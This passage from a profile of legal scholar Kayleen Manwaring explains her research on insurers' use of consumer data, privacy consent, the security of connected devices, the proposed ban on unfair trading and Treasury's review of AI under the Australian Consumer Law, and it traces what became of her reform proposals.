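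Bednarz and Manwaring welcomed the new duty and saw a way an insurer's data could help customers. An insurer can't use a misrepresentation to avoid a claim if it would have offered the same terms anyway. So if its data already showed that a customer smoked, and it insured her on that basis, it should not be able to reject her claim because she hadn't mentioned smoking.

The hard part is proving what the insurer knew. Courts have held that an insurer does not automatically know everything, such as a newspaper extract, in its paper files. Bednarz and Manwaring thought a company with modern digital systems should not be able to claim ignorance so easily, but they acknowledged the new rules were untested.

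Under section 13 of the Insurance Contracts Act, insurer and customer must also act with the utmost good faith. An insurer must meet commercial standards of decency and fairness and consider the customer's interests, but it doesn't have to put them before its own. Bednarz and Manwaring argued that an insurer that analyses a customer's data should at least tell her what it found and how this could affect a claim. They also thought an insurer could breach the duty by knowingly using an unexplainable model without trying to control its bias.

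Bednarz and Manwaring admitted that their argument about telling customers went against an earlier decision, *Kelly v New Zealand Insurance*. There, the insurer had a loss adjuster's report that mentioned several expensive items in the customer's house. The insurer accepted a higher premium without explaining what would happen if he didn't list them, and the court found no breach. If that report wasn't specific enough to create a duty to warn him, a model's guess about what is in a house looks like an even weaker basis for one. Bednarz and Manwaring answered that higher standards should apply because the new technology gives insurers such a large advantage. A court might agree, but customers can't yet rely on that argument.

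An applicant who is refused insurance may have no remedy, because the duty of good faith is a term of the insurance contract and she has no contract with the insurer. She can ask for written reasons for the refusal, but the Act doesn't specify how detailed they must be. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial services, can enforce the duty through civil penalties. Bednarz and Manwaring thought this could help if someone detected the breach.

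### Privacy

The 2021 article left out privacy law and assumed that the insurer already had the data. In *Hidden depths*, Bednarz and Manwaring (2022) examined how insurers collect it. According to the University of Sydney, they found that apart from anti-discrimination laws there were no effective constraints on using such data to price contracts. Their 2021 conclusion was less blunt, as they saw some promise in good faith and the new disclosure rules. The two conclusions are compatible if "effective" means that a customer could rely on the constraint now.

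Under privacy law, a business that buys, sells or shares personal data generally needs the person's consent or another recognised basis, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurers have a lot of data about us* explains. But people often "agree" to broad terms when they join a loyalty scheme, and the 2022 article argued that they then have no control over how others use the data.

Businesses can also remove identifying details from data so that the law no longer treats it as personal information. InsuranceNewsNet reports that insurers often receive outside data in this form or as group averages. Someone may still be able to identify individuals by combining the de-identified data with other data, and an insurer can price a policy using a neighbourhood average without identifying anyone. Bednarz and Manwaring gave a talk in December 2025 on how non-personal data could harm consumers.

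### Do Australian insurers use this data?

In 2021 Bednarz and Manwaring could not confirm that insurers were analysing extrinsic data on a large scale. Most of their evidence came from abroad. Some British insurers had acknowledged in 2016 that they used machine learning to price car and home insurance, and some American life insurers were looking at applicants' social media accounts. In 2022, according to SmartCompany, Bednarz told the news site Crikey it was safe to assume that Australian insurers were investigating new sources of data or even already using them.

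ASIC's *Road testing transparency in car insurance premiums* (2026) provides newer evidence but does not settle the question. ASIC examined documents that five insurers sent to 320 customers under eight brands, which together held about 72% of the car insurance market. None of the quotes or renewal notices explained the key factors behind the premium. In a separate guide, one insurer told customers that it collected information on pricing factors "from you and other sources", and that it could add or remove factors as it saw fit. The other sources could include a loyalty scheme or something as ordinary as a database of past claims. ASIC did not inspect the insurers' pricing models.

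ASIC also commissioned a survey of 2,039 people. Among those whose premiums had gone up, 53% said the insurer gave no reason, and only 11% recalled a reason specific to them or their car. A review by the committee that monitors the industry's code of practice similarly found that seven of 13 car insurers asked for personal details without explaining their relevance, according to (Re)in Asia's *Australia's GI Code Committee flags unclear data use, refusal failures* (2025). Bednarz and Manwaring were therefore right that customers know little about how insurers set their premiums. It is still uncertain how much extrinsic data Australian insurers use.

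### What counts as informed consent?

An insurer that gets data from a loyalty scheme may be relying on consent the customer gave by ticking a box years earlier. In *(mis)Informed Consent in Australia*, Manwaring, Kemp and Nicholls (2021) asked whether this kind of consent protects people when businesses collect and share their data. All three worked at UNSW. The Australian and New Zealand chapter of the International Association of Privacy Professionals funded their 139-page report.

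They analysed the Privacy Act and the Competition and Consumer Act, which contains the ACL, and looked at how the privacy and consumer regulators enforced them. They also considered business practices, consumer expectations and people's behaviour. They recommended changes to the rules on data handling and standard-form agreements.

Manwaring (2022), in *'Click Here to (Dis)agree'*, examined one weakness in more detail. The Privacy Act's definition of consent says only that it may be express or implied. She looked for more guidance in court decisions, but found few of them. The privacy regulator's guidelines are more detailed but not legally binding. They say that a person must be adequately informed, agree voluntarily and be capable of consenting, and that the consent must be current and specific.

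This matters to a shopper who joined a loyalty scheme for the discounts and later finds that an insurer has her grocery history. Under the guidelines, she could argue that she never gave informed or specific consent to that use. The company could reply that she ticked the box, and that the Act doesn't expressly require more.

### Repair and quantum technologies

Manwaring also studied what happens when connected devices, the subject of her doctorate, stop working. In *'Slowing down the loop'*, Manwaring (2024) found a gap in the ACL's consumer guarantees. The law generally requires goods to be durable, but a company that provides a service only has to use due care and skill. Many connected devices are goods that depend on a service. A smart fridge might keep food cold for ten years while the software provider supports it for only two. After that, the touchscreen might stop working or become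 easier to hack. Some devices are useless without a remote service, and the provider can shut that service down while the hardware is still in good condition.

Her research on quantum technologies, mostly with Susanne Lloyd-Jones, is further from consumer law. A powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that now protects data. According to Startup Daily's *Susanne Lloyd-Jones & Kayleen Manwaring*, the two worked with Lyria Bennett Moses to study whether Australian law and policy could support a move to encryption that resists such attacks. Their project led to a policy brief in September 2024, *Quantum Resilience in the Australian National Security Legislative Framework*.

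Lloyd-Jones and Manwaring (2026), in *Collaboration in the Australian Quantum Ecosystem*, found that people who write about research policy constantly use the word "collaboration" but often leave it undefined. It can mean anything from exchanging emails to setting up a formal partnership, so a physicist working with a foreign colleague may be unsure when ordinary cooperation could break export control or foreign interference laws.

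Lloyd-Jones carried out this small preliminary study with a research assistant, and Manwaring was mentor and co-author. They relied on public documents, including submissions from 15 organisations that had contributed to reviews of both research policy and defence export controls. They identified a likely source of confusion but could not measure how often it affects people's work, because they did not interview researchers.

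## What changes to the law has she called for, and what has come of them?

Manwaring has called for compulsory security standards for connected devices, an unfair trading ban that regulators could update quickly, and stronger powers to find out how firms use consumer data. By late 2026 Australia had the device standards, but the ban had not taken effect, and Treasury had concluded that AI was no reason to change the ACCC's powers.

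### Security standards for connected devices

In September 2020 the federal government published a voluntary code of practice on the security of consumer devices such as smart televisions and baby monitors. Manwaring and Roger Clarke criticised it that month in an article for The Conversation, which UNSW republished as *Are your devices spying on you?* (2021). They expanded the argument in *Is Your Television Spying on You?* (2021).

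The government gave priority to three of the code's 13 principles: no weak or duplicated default passwords, a policy for handling reports of security flaws, and secure software updates. Manwaring and Clarke objected mainly that manufacturers could ignore all 13. Company directors have to act in the interests of their shareholders, and better security costs money, so encouragement was unlikely to change much. The code might even make things worse if shoppers assumed that any device on sale must be secure.

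They had some evidence for this. In 2017 UNSW researchers tested 20 household devices for a consumer group, the Australian Communications Consumer Action Network (ACCAN), and found a security flaw in every one. Britain tried a similar voluntary code in 2018, and by July 2020 its government had concluded that poor security was "still commonplace". California already required manufacturers to fit "reasonable" security features. That duty was much vaguer than the Australian code, but a regulator could enforce it.

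Shoppers could not fix the problem by choosing more carefully, partly because insecure devices also harm other people, and few shoppers would pay extra for a safer camera to protect strangers. Attackers can hijack thousands of cameras and use them to overwhelm a website, usually without the owners noticing.

Manwaring and Clarke wanted government, industry and community groups to write binding rules together and amend them quickly as technology changed. A well-funded regulator would enforce the rules with formal sanctions. They suspected the government had chosen a voluntary code because it feared binding rules would become outdated quickly and slow innovation. They accepted that such rules are hard to draft, but thought this did not excuse leaving consumers unprotected.

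The government later changed course, and Parliament passed the Cyber Security Act 2024, which lets the minister set compulsory standards for smart devices. The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) states that under these standards manufacturers have to declare that a product complies and state how long they will support it. The first standard, in rules made in 2025, took effect on 4 March 2026. It bans shared default passwords and requires manufacturers to publish how to report security flaws and the date until which they will provide security updates. The Department of Home Affairs can order a firm to fix a breach, stop selling a device or recall it.

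This is close to what Manwaring and Clarke asked for, except on updates. A manufacturer must publish its support period but can choose how long it lasts, so it can still sell a smart fridge whose software support ends after two years.

It is hard to tell how much their criticism contributed. ACCAN had also asked for compulsory rules, and Britain's took effect in 2024, before Australia passed its Act. Manwaring took part in the later consultation, co-writing a 2024 submission to Home Affairs with six others.

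### Data and disputes on digital platforms

Manwaring's April 2022 submission to the ACCC's inquiry into digital platforms was on UNSW Allens Hub letterhead, but she alone signed it and described it as "my view". It included the plan from her thesis for regulating manipulation, as well as proposals on data and disputes.

She argued that the more data a platform holds, the more harm a breach can do, so the law should push platforms to collect less data and delete it sooner. She proposed strict liability for data breaches, which would make a company liable even if it had not been careless. The penalty would depend on how much data the company held or how many people the breach harmed. A company with old records on ten million former customers would then have a good financial reason to delete them. The idea came from a 2021 submission she wrote with ten others.

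She also wanted consumers to be able to move their data to a competing service, with privacy safeguards on the transfer and the old provider deleting its copy by default. This would make it easier to leave a platform.

Her proposals on disputes responded to the cost and delay of going to court. Few people would sue a multinational company over a $150 purchase. She supported the ACCC's proposals for an independent ombudsman and minimum standards for handling complaints. She also wanted to ban contract terms that force consumers into arbitration or foreign courts, and to let competitors sue over unfair conduct. Competitors had brought many of the important cases on misleading conduct, and a business is more likely than a single customer to be able to afford to sue.

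In its report later that year, the ACCC recommended a general ban on unfair trading practices, complaint-handling standards for platforms and an ombudsman. The government agreed in principle in December 2023. But the ACCC had favoured a ban and an ombudsman before Manwaring wrote to it, so its report isn't evidence that she persuaded it.

One reform she supported became law fairly soon. She had said a bill then before Parliament to strengthen the rules on unfair contract terms could address several of the harms. Parliament passed a later version in 2022, and courts can now impose substantial penalties on businesses that use such terms.

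### The ban on unfair trading practices

In November 2023 Manwaring, her UNSW colleague May Fong Cheong and Mark Brady of Charles Darwin University responded to a Treasury consultation on unfair trading. Their response, UNSW Allens Hub's *Protecting consumers from unfair trading practices* (2023), names the author of each answer, and the others did not necessarily agree with that answer.

In answers she wrote alone, Manwaring again proposed the plan from her thesis, renaming the blacklist a "denylist". The list was meant to give firms advance guidance, which a general ban does not. She compared the power to halt a doubtful practice during a review to the financial regulator's existing power to stop a company's fundraising.

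She thought a ban on all digital manipulation would be "both unrealistic and likely unwarranted". She left open whether personalised prices were unfair and which biases advertisers could legitimately exploit. She thought the most urgent cases involved children, people with disabilities or addictions, people on low incomes and other vulnerable groups, though Jessica, the busy business owner in her own example, does not obviously belong to any of them.

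Cheong separately proposed adopting the European Union's test of unfairness, which could help in such cases. A court would ask whether the trader had fallen below the standard of care and honest practice expected in its field. It would also ask whether the conduct had impaired consumers' ability to make an informed decision and led them to buy something they would otherwise have refused. Jessica might well have ordered her flowers elsewhere if she had known why the price had doubled. She would not have to prove serious moral wrongdoing, which some judges have required for unconscionable conduct.

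Brady and Manwaring argued that penalties on companies were not enough to deter multinational platforms with "deep pockets". In serious and repeated cases, they wanted directors, officers and others who knowingly took part to face penalties too.

In October 2024 the government announced that it would introduce both general and specific prohibitions, the same basic structure Manwaring had proposed. *Consumer law reform* (2024), by the hub's partner law firm, Allens, lists some of the practices the government had in mind, including hiding important information, creating a false sense of urgency, changing a price during a transaction and making it hard to contact the business about a problem.

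Those examples would not clearly help Jessica, because her deadline was real and the price did not change after Max quoted it. She would probably have to argue that the company had hidden important information, or rely on the general ban.

The government published draft legislation in February 2026. Kimberlee Weatherall, Manwaring's co-author on insurance, responded with Jacky Zeng in *Unfair trading practices* (2026). They pointed out that the National AI Plan treats existing laws, including the ACL, as sufficient protection against AI. Under the bill that JD Supra described, the ban would not start until July 2027, if Parliament passed it.

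Opponents of a ban argue that Australia has enough rules already. *Unfair Trading Practices* (2024), a paper on Treasury's follow-up consultation, lists existing provisions on misleading statements, unfair contract terms and unsolicited selling, along with the Spam Act, privacy law and industry codes. Several of these were already being reformed. If a new ban overlaps with them, a business has to check the same advertisement against several tests, and may drop a harmless practice because it can't tell how a court will apply the new test.

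Manwaring's list would remove some of that uncertainty but also create some, because regulators could change it at short notice. A firm could build a product around a lawful practice and then see that practice added to the list. This objection is weaker where the existing rules leave a gap, as she argued they do for manipulation that doesn't mislead anyone about a fact.

### Treasury's review of AI

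In October and November 2024, the Australian Treasury (2024) consulted on whether the ACL was suitable for AI. It asked how existing principles apply to AI products, what remedies consumers have, and how to divide liability between manufacturers and suppliers. Manwaring and Cheong made a joint submission, which UNSW lists by title only. The closest public indication of their interests is a talk they gave that December on changing manufacturers' liability for self-driving vehicles, which is related to Treasury's question about liability.

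Manwaring had also been one of five authors of UNSW Allens Hub's *Supporting Responsible AI* (2023), a response to an earlier federal discussion paper.

In October 2025 the Australian Treasury concluded that the ACL was "generally well adapted" to AI. It argued that broad principles can cover products that did not exist when Parliament wrote the law. Detailed rules may be clearer for a while, but they leave gaps once the market changes. Treasury expected court decisions to reduce the remaining uncertainty. AFIA's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* gives a similar view from the finance industry, which wanted the government to keep monitoring the existing provisions but not add any specifically for AI.

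Manwaring had argued almost the opposite, that guidance from the courts comes too slowly. Treasury acknowledged that courts had rarely considered some parts of the ACL. It hoped that separate reforms would lead to more cases by letting regulators sue businesses that refuse to provide refunds or repairs.

Some respondents to the review raised a problem very like the one in her thesis. They said that misleading conduct is easier to prove when a consumer gets a fact wrong than when an advertisement changes how the consumer makes decisions. Treasury replied that the existing bans apply to personalised advertising whatever technology delivers it, and that the planned ban on unfair trading, which Parliament had not passed, would cover manipulative online practices.

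Treasury also rejected a separate legal category for digital products. The ACL gives buyers different rights for goods and services, and it can be hard to tell which rules apply to products such as a security camera that stores its footage online. Treasury thought a court would most likely treat the camera and its online storage together as a good. A third category would require the court to choose between three labels and businesses to learn a new set of rules. Treasury said such a big change would make sense only if the present law was clearly failing, and it found no evidence of that.

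Instead, it suggested smaller changes. Parliament could clarify that "goods" include certain digital products and update the definition of a manufacturer. It might also need to adjust the defences available to manufacturers that keep some control over a product after selling it, for example by updating its software. Treasury left these options for consumer ministers to consider.

Some respondents wanted software and security updates guaranteed for a set time, which would help with the gap Manwaring found in her research on repair. Treasury considered new guarantees for all software to be outside the review's scope. It also found that AI required no change to the ACCC's powers, which does not support her proposals for compulsory disclosure and stop-and-review powers.

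### The cases against Meta

In October 2023, 41 American states sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, accusing it of designing its platforms to hook young people and misleading the public about the risks. The next month, Manwaring and Siddarth Narrain wrote about the litigation in The Conversation, in an article UNSW lists as *41 US states are suing Meta for getting teens hooked on social media*.

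Manwaring cited the article twice in her submission to Treasury later that month, once on the need to protect children and once on unfair practices by large platforms. At that stage the states had not proved their allegations.

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided that Meta, in designing Instagram, and Google, in designing YouTube, had been negligent, and that both should have warned users of the risks. The plaintiff, aged 20, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. According to Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll because American law protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The jury awarded her $6 million and held Meta responsible for 70% and Google for the rest. Both companies said they would appeal.

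Manwaring commented the next day in the Science Media Centre's *Meta and Google lose social media addiction lawsuit in the US* (2026). She noted that the damages were small for companies of that size, but thought similar claims were inevitable and that both companies would pursue every possible appeal to protect their business models.

She doubted that an Australian court would necessarily reach the same result. Public anger at social media had probably influenced the Los Angeles jury, she said, and in Australia judges decide negligence cases without juries. That is true of most Australian cases, although Victoria still allows juries in personal injury claims.

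She thought Australian claimants might use the ACL's provisions on misleading and unconscionable conduct. A New Mexico jury had found Meta liable under that state's consumer protection law the day before the Los Angeles verdict. But she warned that Australian courts had rejected similar unconscionable conduct claims about gambling addiction. She did not name the cases, but one likely example is *Guy v Crown Melbourne*, in which the Federal Court in 2018 dismissed a former gambler's claim about the design of a poker machine. Manwaring pointed out that the gambling claims involved adults, so a case about children might go differently.

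She also hoped the government would review its draft ban on unfair trading to make sure it covered the kind of conduct in the Los Angeles case.

### Official citations of her work

According to Manwaring's UNSW profile, her work has been cited by the Australian and New South Wales law reform commissions, the OECD, the World Economic Forum, the Australian Human Rights Commission and several other bodies. The profile does not identify the documents, so it is unclear what most of these bodies used her work for. A citation does not show that a body adopted her proposals, since official bodies often cite submissions they disagree with.

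She had sent work to some of these bodies herself. In February 2017 she emailed her forthcoming article on regulatory disconnection to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an American government agency on the list. She explained that she was responding to a question about the challenges of connected devices and wanted the agency to consider others (Manwaring, 2017, *Internet of Things Request for Comment 2017*). The email does not show whether or how the agency used the article.

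She also co-wrote, with four others, a 2018 submission to the New South Wales Law Reform Commission on what should happen to people's digital assets when they die or lose capacity. ACOLA, also on the list, had commissioned her 2019 paper with Cachelin Hall for one of its projects.
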